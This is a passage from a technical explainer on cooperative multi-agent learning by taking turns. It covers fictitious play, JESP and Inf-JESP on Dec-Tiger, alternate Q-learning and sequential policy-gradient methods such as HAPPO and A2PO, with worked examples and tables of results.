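| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents start in the bottom left corner, where they earn 1. From each nonzero entry except the 7, exactly one agent can improve, and its best move leads to the next number. The path goes up, right, down, left, up and right to 7, the team optimum and the only deterministic equilibrium. Both procedures follow this path, but at very different speeds.

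| Reward | Turn-taking reaches it on turn | Fictitious play first earns it in round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 38 |
| 6 | 5 | 174 |
| 7 | 6 | 990 |

In round 38, the agents start playing row 3 and column 2, which earns 5. Agent 1 could earn 6 by switching to row 2. But agent 2 has never played column 2 or 3 before, so against its past actions row 2 would have earned nothing, while row 3 would have earned 136 in total. Each new round adds 6 to row 2's total and 5 to row 3's, so the gap closes by 1 per round and agent 1 takes 136 rounds to switch. Over those rounds, agent 2's total for column 2 grows to 815 while its total for column 3 stays at 0, so the next wait is 816 rounds.

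Each wait is several times longer than the last, and the multiplier grows with the rewards. With six actions each, the waits grow by factors of about 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the agents first play the optimum after about 4.6 million rounds, whereas turn-taking needs ten turns. Panageas and colleagues prove that with $n$ actions each, fictitious play needs a number of rounds at least proportional to $4^n\big((n/2-2)!\big)^4$, which grows faster than any exponential. The result holds however the agents break ties. It assumes that they start in the bottom left corner, but a random start lands there with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected time is still super-exponential.

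Turn-taking is quick here because an agent replies only to its partner's current action. Gradually forgetting old rounds would also help. If their weight shrank by 10% per round, agent 1 would switch from row 3 to row 2 after at most 18 rounds instead of 136.

The theorem concerns very accurate equilibria, and for four actions the proof covers only $\varepsilon$ below about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. The agents reach a rough equilibrium much earlier. After 173 rounds, neither could gain more than 0.24 on average against the other's record, but that record is worth only about 4.5 to the team, compared with 7 at the optimum.

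### Typical games

Turn-taking is much faster in random games than in the worst case. Durand and Gaujal consider potential games in which the potential of each joint action is an independent random number. The average number of turns is about $1.78N$ for large $N$, regardless of how many actions the agents have. For five agents that is about nine turns, compared with a worst case of 50,000 if each has ten actions. The last four turns only confirm that no agent would gain by changing its action. They also prove that no other local search method finds an equilibrium faster on average in these games.

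With two agents and a large table, Mimun and colleagues find that the average number of changes is $e - 1$, or about 1.72. They also vary how much the agents' interests overlap. In their random games, the agents have the same payoff for each joint action with probability $p$, and independent payoffs otherwise. As the number of actions grows, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to 1 for any fixed $p$ above zero, however small, but to 0 if $p = 0$.

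Learning is fast in random games partly because they have so many equilibria. With five agents and ten actions each, a joint action is an equilibrium if it is the best of 46 entries, counting itself and the nine alternatives for each agent. On average, about 2,170 of the 100,000 joint actions are equilibria, so the agents soon reach one.

Turn-taking seldom reaches a very good equilibrium. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, calculate which equilibrium it reaches from a random start. When each player has 100 actions, their formulas for large payoff tables give about 50 equilibria. Turn-taking ends on average at about the 22nd best, compared with about the 25th for an equilibrium picked at random. It reaches the best one less than 3% of the time.

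Real teams don't have independent random rewards. In a many-step problem, for example, two policies that differ only in one rarely visited state earn almost the same. Smoothed analysis makes the weaker assumption that an adversary designs the game and a little random noise then changes its payoffs. Most of the gains in a very long run must be tiny, and noise makes it unlikely that many successive gains are all tiny.

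Boodaghians and colleagues apply this to network coordination games, where each pair of linked agents has its own small reward table and the team earns the sum. If every agent is linked to every other and has a fixed number of actions, turn-taking with noisy payoffs takes polynomial time with high probability. For other networks, they prove only a quasi-polynomial bound, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) gives a polynomial bound for networks where each agent has few links. For general congestion games, *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) shows that noise on the delays makes approximate equilibria easy to compute.

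Polynomial bounds can still be enormous. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) gives a bound of order $n^{7.83}$ for agents with two actions each. For 100 agents, that is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ steps, although real runs are usually far shorter.

The assumptions also exclude many teams that learn over time. The noise must affect each payoff independently, but if a designer rewards a team only for reaching a goal, most of its payoffs are exactly zero. The bounds for network games also grow quickly with the number of actions per agent, and if each action is a complete policy for a many-step problem, that number is exponential in the number of states.

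## How does it work when each agent sees something different?

In most of the teams so far, every agent could see the whole situation. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has only its own observations, so it has to respond to its partners without knowing what they have seen or, as a result, what they are about to do. In Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, agents take turns in the usual way, but the problem each agent has to solve on its turn is hard.

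They illustrated it with Dec-Tiger, a test problem that researchers still use. Two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure, and both arrangements are equally likely. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 85%, independently of the other. When anyone opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are again placed at random, and whatever the agents hear at that step is uninformative. Neither agent learns what the other does or hears, and neither sees the reward, so an agent can open the tiger's door without knowing it.

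| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

### Guessing what the partner remembers

On its turn, an agent knows its partner's policy, which maps the list of sounds the partner has heard to an action. The policy doesn't need the partner's past actions as input, because an agent that acts deterministically can work out its own past actions from its observations (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*). The agent doesn't know the tiger's position or the list of sounds its partner has heard, so it keeps a probability for every combination of the two. This set of probabilities is its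 belief.

Suppose both agents have listened once and agent 1 heard the tiger on the left. Its partner's policy is to listen once and then open the door opposite the one where it heard the tiger. Agent 1 can now open the right-hand door or listen again.

| Tiger | Partner heard | Probability | Partner now opens | Reward if agent 1 opens right | Reward if agent 1 listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
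| Left | Left | 0.7225 | Right | 20 | 9 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 | Left | −100 | −101 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 | Right | −50 | −101 |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 | Left | −100 | 9 |
| Average | | | | −12.2 | −7.5 |

Agent 1 is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. Its best response is still to listen, because its partner has heard the opposite sound about a quarter of the time, and the two would then open different doors. If agent 1 assumed that its partner would always open the same door, it would wrongly expect a reward of 9.5 from opening the right-hand one.

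After taking action $a_1$ and observing $o_1$, agent 1 updates its belief $B$ to

$$B'\big(s', (h_2, o_2)\big) \;\propto\; \sum_s B(s, h_2)\, P\big(s', o_1, o_2 \mid s, a_1, \pi_2(h_2)\big).$$

For each memory $h_2$ that the partner might have, the agent looks up what the partner would do and multiplies by the probability of everything that could follow, including the sound the agent just heard. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent now has an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden information, which it can solve by starting at the last step, finding the best action for each belief it might hold there, and working backwards.

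Here is a complete run of the three-step game, starting with two agents that always listen.

| | Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both listen at every step | −6 |
| Agent 1's turn | Agent 1 listens twice, then opens the door opposite the sounds if they agree and listens again if they don't | −0.28 |
| Agent 2's turn | Agent 2 adopts the same rule | 5.19 |

Neither agent can improve after that. (Nair and colleagues print −6 as the optimum for three steps. That is what listening throughout earns, and the run shows that their payoffs allow more.)

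### Memories that grow with time

With two possible sounds per step, a partner that has listened six times can have any of 64 memories. In a game of seven steps, the agent's last decision therefore depends on 128 combinations of tiger position and partner memory. Four partners would have $64^4$, or about 17 million, combinations of memories between them.

The number of policies grows even faster. In a three-step game, an agent can be in seven situations: one before hearing anything, two after one sound and four after two. With three actions in each, it has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies, and a pair of agents has about 4.8 million joint ones. In the experiments of Nair and colleagues, checking every joint policy took about 4 million evaluations, while JESP needed about 7,000, or roughly three turns of 2,187. But with seven steps, each agent has about $4 \times 10^{60}$ policies, so trying them all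 on every turn is also infeasible.

Working backwards over beliefs avoids that search. For three steps it took too little time to measure, while trying every policy took more than five minutes. But each extra step multiplies the work by about 12, because the agent has to consider three actions of its own, two sounds it might hear and two its partner might hear. It took 0.11 seconds for five steps, 1.36 for six and 30 for seven. Even at a factor of 12 per step, a game of 20 steps would take about 100 million years on the same computer.

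### Replacing histories with controllers

*Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by giving agents a fixed amount of memory. A finite-state controller is a set of nodes that each specify an action, and each observation moves the agent to another node. A simple controller for Dec-Tiger needs five nodes, which track how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The agent listens until the difference reaches two, opens the opposite door and starts again from zero.

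An agent no longer has to guess everything its partner has heard, only which node its partner is in. In this method, Inf-JESP, the hidden state on agent $i$'s turn is

$$e = \langle s,\; n_{-i},\; o_i \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $n_{-i}$ lists the current nodes of the other agents and $o_i$ is agent $i$'s latest observation. Against a six-node partner in Dec-Tiger there are $2 \times 6 \times 2 = 24$ such states, however long the game lasts.

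The hidden state includes the agent's own observation because standard solvers assume that the probability of an observation depends only on the agent's action and the new state. In Dec-Tiger, what the agent hears is informative only if its partner has just listened. That depends on the partner's previous node, which the new node may not reveal. Including the observation in the state makes the solver's assumption hold.

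On its turn, an agent builds this single-agent problem from its partners' controllers, and a standard solver runs on it for up to five seconds. The algorithm turns the solution into a new controller and solves a set of linear equations to calculate exactly what the team would earn with it. As usual, the agent switches only if the team would earn more.

Here that rule settles ties and also rejects worse controllers, which a solver can return when it runs out of time. The rule also guarantees that the run ends, by the same counting argument as before, though there can be many controllers to count. Dec-Tiger has at most $3^5 \times 5^{10}$, or about 2.4 billion, five-node controllers. If the solver were exact, the run would end at a Nash equilibrium among controllers of the permitted size. A larger size allows more policies and possibly better equilibria.

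Each controller is a best response to particular partners, and those partners later change. An agent may then receive an observation that was impossible with the earlier partners. Inf-JESP handles this with a default rule that keeps the agent in its current node.

### Where the search starts

Random starting controllers can lead to very poor equilibria. If both agents in Dec-Tiger open the right-hand door at every step, they earn $(20 - 50)/2 = -15$ per step on average, because the tiger is placed at random each time and the sounds carry no information. The average would fall to −46 if one agent listened instead, and to −100 if it opened the other door, so this is an equilibrium. With the discount factor of 0.9 that You et al. use, it has a total value of −150, compared with −20 for two agents that always listen.

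One remedy is to start many times and keep the best result, and another is to start from a sensible guess. You et al. first solve an easier problem in which a single planner sees all the observations and controls every agent. Each agent sees only its own observations, so it can't follow that plan directly and instead extracts a controller from it by guessing what the others observed. In one version, the controller moves between nodes at random, according to how probable the others' observations are. In the other, it assumes that the others observed whatever is most probable. If the planner would open the right-hand door once both agents have heard the tiger on the left, an agent using the second version opens it after hearing a single sound on the left. This is overconfident, and the agents then have to correct it in their best-response turns.

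The table gives the value reached, with the number of turns in brackets. This number includes the last turns, in which nobody improved. The near-optimal values come from FB-HSVI, an algorithm that plans for the whole team at once.

| Problem | Near-optimal | One random start, average | Best of 100 random starts | Pooled start, random guess | Pooled start, likeliest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
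| Dec-Tiger | 13.448 | −35.47 (21) | 13.44 (33) | 13.44 (27) | 13.44 (36) |
| Recycling robots | 31.929 | 30.60 (3) | 31.62 (3) | 26.57 (3) | 25.65 (3) |
| Meeting in a grid | 5.802 | 5.79 (3) | 5.81 (4) | 5.81 (3) | 5.81 (3) |
| Box-pushing | 224.43 | not run | not run | 220.25 (6) | 203.41 (8) |
| Mars rovers | 26.94 | not run | not run | 24.17 (5) | 26.91 (6) |

In Dec-Tiger, a single random start does worse on average than always listening. The 13.44 for random starts is the best result from a batch of 100 starts, averaged over five batches, and each batch took about three and a half hours. The pooled starts reached the same value in about 200 seconds.

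In Recycling, where two robots collect cans and have to keep their batteries charged, the pooled starts did worse than the average random start. Both runs stopped after three turns, and a run with two agents ends after two turns without improvement, so only the first turn improved anything. You et al. leave open how to build a better starting policy. Their algorithm is deterministic once the start is fixed, so rerunning it from a pooled start gives the same result.

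Random restarts work well when good starting points are fairly common. If one start succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $m$ starts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^m$. With $p = 5\%$, all 100 of 100 starts fail less than 1% of the time. A 95% chance of success takes about $3/p$ starts. In the earlier ten-agent game, where $p$ was 1 in 512, that is about 1,500 starts, and with twenty agents it is about 1.6 million. Someone also has to compare the runs and choose the best, which is easy for a planner with a model of the problem and harder for agents that learn by acting.

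Nair and colleagues had already seen random restarts help in a variant of Dec-Tiger that removed the penalty for both agents opening the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it. Over two steps, the pair can earn 20 by both opening that door each time. JESP sometimes stopped at −4, with both agents listening twice, because an agent that opened the door alone would risk a reward of −101. With random restarts, it found the policy that earns 20.

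### When signalling doesn't pay

Agents that see different things can also get stuck because they fail to share information. Suppose a treasure is behind the left or right door with equal probability, and only agent 1 can see which. Agent 2 opens a door, and the team earns 10 if the treasure is behind it. Agent 1 can raise a flag, and agent 2 can check whether the flag is up before choosing. Each of these two actions reduces the team's reward by 1.

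| | Agent 2 ignores the flag and opens left | Agent 2 checks the flag and opens right if it is up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 never raises the flag | 5 | 4 |
| Agent 1 raises it when the treasure is on the right | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Raising the flag or checking it is a waste unless the other agent does its part. So a team that starts in the top left corner stays there and earns 5, although it could earn 8.5 if both agents changed. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches it to a channel that learning agents ignore. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (Bhuckory and Krishnamachari, 2024) analyses a similar situation. One agent sometimes needs help and can signal always, never, only when it needs help or only when it doesn't, and the other can respond to the signal or ignore it.

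Whether the team learns to signal depends on the starting policy. If agent 2 starts by choosing a door at random, ignoring the flag, agent 1 gains nothing by signalling and the team ends up at 5. The same happens if agent 2 learns first against an agent 1 that raises its flag at random. But if the starting policy is picked at random from agent 1's four deterministic plans, half the time the flag depends on what agent 1 sees. Agent 2's best response is then to check the flag, and the team reaches 8.5. Inf-JESP's random starts are of this second kind, since each agent draws a whole deterministic controller.

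Learning gets stuck when it starts from a plan that pools the agents' observations. A planner with access to everything agent 1 sees gains nothing from having the agents raise or check a flag. The controllers taken from its plan therefore neither signal nor listen, and changing one agent's controller alone cannot improve the result.

In many problems the agents have no flag but can read each other's movements. For example, if a robot turns back at a junction, its partner can infer that the road is blocked. Sinha and colleagues call this kind of strategic signalling a basic difficulty of Dec-POMDPs. Their risk-seeking updates, which give extra weight to high but unlikely rewards, are one way to search beyond a poor equilibrium.

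*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an attempt to break the deadlock directly by rewarding agents for sending informative messages and for reacting to them. In its Treasure Hunt game, one agent can easily find the treasure but never reach it, and the other can reach it but searches slowly. The rewards helped the agents find a useful code but didn't fully solve what the paper calls the joint exploration problem. In a typical successful run, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there.

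### Planning with only a simulator

Inf-JESP needs the exact probabilities of every transition and observation, but Monte-Carlo JESP, introduced in *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), needs only a simulator. It places the partners' controllers inside the simulator, so the learning agent effectively faces a single-agent problem. It builds the agent's new controller one node at a time. For each node it keeps a sample of situations the agent might be in, and a search algorithm spends one second finding a good action for them. It adds a new node only if no existing one has a similar belief and the controller has not reached its maximum size, which was 10, 30 or 50 nodes in the experiments.

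This method also starts from a pooled plan, but its search is partly random, so restarts give different results. In Dec-Tiger, a single start averaged −2.33, and the best of 20 reached 13.44. The average is not directly comparable with Inf-JESP's −35.47, which came from random controllers. In box-pushing, a single start averaged 220.94, and the best of 20 reached 223.84, slightly above Inf-JESP's 220.25 and close to the near-optimal 224.43. In Recycling, the best of 20 reached 31.92, so restarts made up for the poor pooled start. Runs usually took three to six turns.

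The method is slower, as one would expect without a model. In the Mars rover problem, a single start took 349 seconds on average, compared with 122 for Inf-JESP. Cutting the method's memory limit from 50 nodes to 10 lowered the team's reward from the first turn in both box-pushing and the Mars rover problem.

In Dec-Tiger, You and colleagues made best responses more accurate by raising the search time per decision from 1 second to as much as 30. Results improved on average and varied less, but fewer runs happened to reach very good values. Some inaccuracy can therefore be useful for a planner that keeps only the best of many restarts.

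### Problems with millions of states

You, Schutz and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics*, consider tasks in which only the starting state is uncertain. Every action has one possible result, and every situation produces one possible observation. Many robot planning problems are close to this when described at a high enough level, for example as checking whether a door is open.

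If the partners follow fixed deterministic controllers, the agent's best-response problem is provably deterministic too. The partners' nodes determine their actions, the actions determine the next state and everyone's observations, and the observations determine the partners' next nodes. So for any plan the agent follows, each possible starting state leads to only one course of events. The agent begins with a list of possible starting states and can only rule them out as it observes more, whereas in Dec-Tiger the number of memories a partner might have doubles with every step.

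Their method, Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning (IDPP), is JESP with a solver that exploits this. Each agent first plans a reply to partners it assumes can see the whole state. IDPP doesn't start from a pooled plan because, with about 1,800 possible observations per agent, a pair has more than 3 million joint observations.

You et al. tested it on two kinds of two-agent task. In the route-finding task, each agent has to reach its own goal on a grid where some roads may be blocked, and it learns whether a road is open only when it is at one end of that road. Each arrival earns 500, less the distance travelled. In the delivery task, the agents carry boxes to marked squares and see only the cells around them. The table gives average returns and computing time in seconds.

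| Task | States | Inf-JESP | Monte-Carlo JESP | IDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, 3×3 grid, 5 uncertain roads | 2,600 | 918 (24 s) | 874 (159 s) | 913 (2 s) |
| Routes, 4×4 grid, 8 uncertain roads | 65,500 | failed | 744 (198 s) | 868 (15 s) |
| Routes, 4×4 grid, 12 uncertain roads | 1.05 million | failed | 460 (1,381 s) | 798 (571 s) |
| Routes, 5×5 grid, 14 uncertain roads | over 10 million | failed | 531 (4,116 s) | 873 (1,707 s) |
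| Delivery, 5×5 grid, 4 boxes | 2.8 million | failed | 237 (8,510 s) | 316 (4,662 s) |

Inf-JESP ran out of memory or time on all but the smallest tasks, where it did slightly better than IDPP because it solves each best response almost exactly. On the largest route-finding task, IDPP's starting policies gave the team a return of 517, and having the agents learn in turn raised it by more than two-thirds.

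IDPP's published pseudocode leaves out the comparison in Inf-JESP's step 4. The agent adopts each new policy without checking it against the old one, so the team's reward could fall if the solver is inexact. The comparison would be easy to add, since the algorithm already evaluates the joint policy after every turn. It is also unclear how much better the teams could do on the large tasks, because the optimal planner that You and colleagues tried ran out of memory even on the smallest route-finding task, with the game cut to ten steps.

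## What happens when the best responses are learned by neural networks?

In large problems an agent can't compute a best response exactly, but it can train a neural network on experience to approximate one. The network either estimates the value of each action or chooses the action directly. Each turn is then a period of training, which usually ends before the agent has found a true best response. The convergence proofs only partly cover this case, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

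### Swapping two lines of code

Alternate Q-learning, which Su and colleagues proposed, makes a small change to independent Q-learning. In independent Q-learning, all the agents play together and then all update their value estimates from what happened. In alternate Q-learning, all the agents still play together, but they take turns updating, with only one agent updating before they all play again. In the code, this means moving the line for playing inside the loop over agents. Each agent needs to know when its turn comes but doesn't need to know what its partners do.

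Su and colleagues calculate how long a turn must last if the agent can revise all its value estimates exactly. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest reward per step and $R = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. After $t$ revisions, every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value against the current partners if

$$t \ge \frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)\varepsilon\big) - \log(2R + 2\varepsilon)}{\log \gamma}.$$

The partners have changed since the agent's last turn, so its first revision can change an estimate by as much as $2R + 2\varepsilon$. Each later revision changes the estimates by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent needs 73 revisions if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,215 if $\gamma = 0.99$. These counts don't depend on the number of partners.

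An error of $\varepsilon$ does no harm as long as the best action still looks best. Su and colleagues assume a unique best action, which guarantees a gap between it and the other actions, and their proof sets $\varepsilon$ to a sixth of that gap. The agents don't know this gap. They could also face a smaller gap before they reach the end point and pick a worse action, as in the earlier game with 26 actions, where small errors halved the team's reward.

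### A random game and a familiar one

Su and colleagues first tested the method on a game small enough to solve exactly, with 30 states, random rewards and transitions, and three agents with five actions each. Alternating and independent learners got the same amount of play and the same total number of updates, so each alternating agent, which learned only a third of the time, made three times as many updates during its turns. Over five random seeds, the alternating agents took fewer than 100 learning steps to get close to the optimal reward. The independent learners took about 2,000 steps and ended with less reward.

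When the agents computed their revisions exactly, one revision per turn was enough, far fewer than the bound would suggest. Longer turns made the reward rise in steps and more slowly overall. Playing more episodes per turn helped, because the estimates then came closer to an exact revision. The alternating agents kept their lead when Su and colleagues varied how much the agents explored and how random the transitions were. The preprint of this work, *MA2QL* (2022), reports that alternating also helped agents that learned by policy gradient in the same game.

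The preprint's second test uses a game with three actions per agent that closely resembles the climbing game. The alternating agents found the optimum, worth 11, while the independent learners settled on their third actions, worth about 7. The learned values help explain the difference. When the independent learners explored completely at random, one of them valued its actions at −6.3, −5.6 and 2.3, which are average payoffs against a random partner. The alternating agents' values were 11, −30 and 0, the exact payoffs against a partner that always plays its part of the optimum. Relative overgeneralisation disappears because an alternating agent can explore while its partner's actions stay fixed.

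But those values also imply that the first learner's partner was already playing the optimal action. If the partner had started with another action, the alternating agents would also have ended at about 7, as they do in the climbing game.

### Robots and StarCraft

Su and colleagues then used neural networks on three groups of simulated tasks. In the first group, agents move around a plane to cover landmarks, line up or form a circle, and get a reward only when they succeed. In two of these three tasks, the independent learners improved faster early on, but the alternating agents overtook them. In the original versions of the tasks, which have fewer agents and more frequent rewards, the two methods did equally well.

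In the robot tasks, each agent controls some of a robot's joints. The alternating agents did clearly better on all three main tasks and on a humanoid with 17 agents. Su and colleagues suggest that the robots' movements amplify the non-stationarity that simultaneous learning causes.

In the StarCraft tasks, each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings. Alternating helped on three of the six maps. On the other three, the independent learners did about as well, and on one of those both methods won every battle.

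Turn length mattered more here than in the random game. With turns of 4,000 network updates, three agents controlling a hopping robot still did better than independent learners but got stuck at a mediocre gait. With turns of 8,000 or 40,000 updates, they reached the same final reward at different speeds. The best length varies widely between settings. Su and colleagues used 30 updates per turn in the landmark tasks, 50 in StarCraft and 8,000 for the robots.

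### Old experience

Agents that learn with neural networks no longer follow the procedure that the proof describes. To reduce the amount of play they need, each agent stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. Much of that experience comes from play with partners whose policies have since changed, so the agent learns to respond to a mixture of its partners' past policies. In the robot tasks, the buffer holds a million steps and a turn lasts 8,000 updates, so the buffer can hold experience from more than a hundred turns.

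Su and colleagues bound the resulting error in the learning target by

$$\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\max}\, D_{\text{TV}},$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the partners' current behaviour and the average behaviour in the buffer, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, a distance of 0.1 allows an error of 1.1, when no policy can earn more than 10 in total. Independent learners have the same problem. Su and colleagues argue that it is usually smaller when the agents alternate, because only one policy changes at a time.

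### Several updates from one batch

If agents learn only from fresh experience, the team must play a new batch before each agent's update. A team of ten then uses each batch to improve only one policy. Sequential policy-gradient methods avoid this waste by having the agents play one batch together, then update one after another from that batch.

Kuba and colleagues introduced the two best-known methods of this kind in 2022, Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO) and Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO). Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) extended the theory and the tests in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods build on the advantage $A(s, a)$, which is how much more the team earns from joint action $a$ in state $s$ than from its current policies. It splits into one term per agent:

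$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m\big(s, (a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}), a_m\big).$$

For any shared reward and any order of agents, the advantage of a joint action is a sum of one term per agent. Agent $m$'s term is how much its action adds to the expected return, given the actions of the agents before it and averaging over the actions of those after it. The terms sum to the joint advantage because each is the difference between two successive averages, so the intermediate averages cancel. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive term, the joint action therefore has a positive advantage.

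A small example from Zhong and colleagues shows why agents should take earlier choices into account. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they differ, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7, so the team earns 0.75 on average. With such a partner, choosing 1 earns 1.1 on average and choosing 0 earns 0.6, so each agent's best response is to switch to 1. If both switch, the team earns −1, the worst outcome.

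Now let agent 1 go first and raise its probability of choosing 1 from 0.3 to 0.6. Agent 2 should reply to this new policy, but the batch comes from the old one. The probability of a joint action under the new policies is the product of the two new probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by the old ones gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[A] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{\pi_1^{\text{new}}(a_1)}{\pi_1^{\text{old}}(a_1)} \cdot \frac{\pi_2^{\text{new}}(a_2)}{\pi_2^{\text{old}}(a_2)} \cdot A(s, a)\right].$$

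Agent 2 controls only the second ratio. The first is already fixed, so agent 2 can treat it as a weight on each sample. Out of 100 plays under the old policies, we would expect:

| Agent 1 chose | Agent 2 chose | Plays | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 4/7 |
| 1 | 0 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 21 | 2 | 4/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | −1 | 2 |

Without the weights, agent 2 still estimates from its data that choosing 0 earns 0.6 and choosing 1 earns 1.1. If it followed these estimates and also moved to choosing 1 with probability 0.6, the team's reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. With the weights, its estimates are 1.2 for choosing 0 and 0.2 for choosing 1, which are correct against agent 1's new policy. If agent 2 then always chooses 0, the team earns 1.2.

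HAPPO applies this correction as follows.

1. All the agents play a batch with their current policies, and a network that sees the whole state estimates the advantage of each joint action.
2. The algorithm draws a random order of agents.
3. The first agent takes some gradient steps to raise its expected advantage.
4. The algorithm multiplies each sample's advantage by the ratio of that agent's new and old probabilities for the action it took.
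5. The next agent updates with the reweighted advantages, and so on through the team.

The weights correct for changed actions but not for changed states. If the new policies lead the team to places that the batch doesn't cover, the estimates there are useless, so each update has to be small. In theory, an agent can subtract a penalty from its expected gain of

$$\frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

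where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much its policy changes in the state where it changes most. An agent can always get exactly zero by not changing, so the team's reward never falls.

The penalty is far too strict for practical use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages no larger than 1, an agent that moves from a 50–50 choice to 51–49 in every state incurs a penalty of about 7.9 for an expected gain of at most 2. HATRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence. HAPPO instead gives an agent no further credit for moving an action's probability outside a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 times its previous value. Zhong and colleagues prove that both versions improve the team's reward at every step and converge to Nash equilibria. The proof assumes that each agent sees the full state and maximises its objective exactly, while the experiments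 use sampled data, a few gradient steps and often partial observations.

### Correcting the future as well

HAPPO's guarantee covers the whole round, but a single agent's update may undo some of the earlier agents' gains. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the advantage estimates. The weights account for what the earlier agents now do at the current step, but the estimates are still computed as if everyone follows the old policies afterwards.

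Their method, Agent-by-agent Policy Optimization (A2PO), corrects the later steps too. An advantage estimate adds up surprises, meaning the differences between what the team expected and what it got at each later step. A2PO shrinks each surprise according to how likely the actions leading to it have become:

$$\hat A(s_t, a_t) = \delta_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \left(\prod_{j=1}^{k} \lambda \min\Big(1, \frac{\hat\pi(a_{t+j} \mid s_{t+j})}{\pi(a_{t+j} \mid s_{t+j})}\Big)\right) \delta_{t+k}.$$

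Here $\delta_t$ is the surprise at step $t$, $\pi$ is the joint policy that produced the batch, $\hat\pi$ is that policy with the updates so far, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the earlier agents' updates make a later joint action half as likely, every surprise from that step onwards counts half as much.

Wang and colleagues also compare how far each method's estimated gain can be from the true one. Suppose five agents each shift at most 0.1% of their probability in any state, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages no larger than 1. The estimated gain can then be at most 1.0, and their formulas give these error bounds:

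| Method | How the agents update | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) | All at once | 2.0 |
| Coordinated PPO (CoPPO) | All at once, with a joint objective | 0.66 |
| HAPPO | In sequence, one batch | 0.66 |
| A2PO | In sequence, one batch | 0.44, plus the error of its correction |
| Turn-taking with fresh play | In sequence, a new batch each turn | 0.18 |

An update is guaranteed to help only if its estimated gain exceeds the bound. MAPPO's bound is at least twice the largest possible gain, however small the steps, so MAPPO can never guarantee an improvement. CoPPO updates all the agents at once and has the same bound as HAPPO, so a guarantee doesn't require updating agents in sequence. Fresh play gives the tightest bound but needs five times as many batches.

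### Does updating in sequence beat updating together?

Wang and colleagues report that A2PO outperformed strong baselines in StarCraft, robot control, landmark tasks and full football matches. Zhong and colleagues' results are more mixed. They compared their methods with MAPPO and with QMIX, which learns a single value function for the team and splits it among the agents. Averaging their median win rates over the StarCraft maps gives:

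| | HAPPO | HATRPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard maps | 84.2% | 89.2% | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| Five maps with more varied units | 40.4% | 40.9% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

HAPPO beat MAPPO on five of the 15 maps. HATRPO beat MAPPO on seven and tied with it on two. Updating agents in sequence gave no clear advantage on these maps.

In simulated football, HAPPO scored more often than MAPPO in all five scenarios. Its scoring rate was 96.9% against MAPPO's 94.9% in the simplest scenario, and 88.1% against 77.4% in a difficult counterattack. When 17 agents controlled a humanoid robot, HAPPO learned to walk but MAPPO learned nothing.

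These comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating in sequence, because MAPPO also used one shared network for all the agents. Sharing can hurt performance when agents need to behave differently. Suppose ten agents are rewarded only if the first five choose 0 and the rest choose 1, or the other way round. If they all follow the same policy, the best they can do is choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, which succeeds 0.2% of the time. Telling the network which agent it is controlling removes this limit, but Zhong and colleagues found that sharing still hurt performance when the agents had very different roles. HAPPO also did worse on a walking robot when they made its agents share one network.

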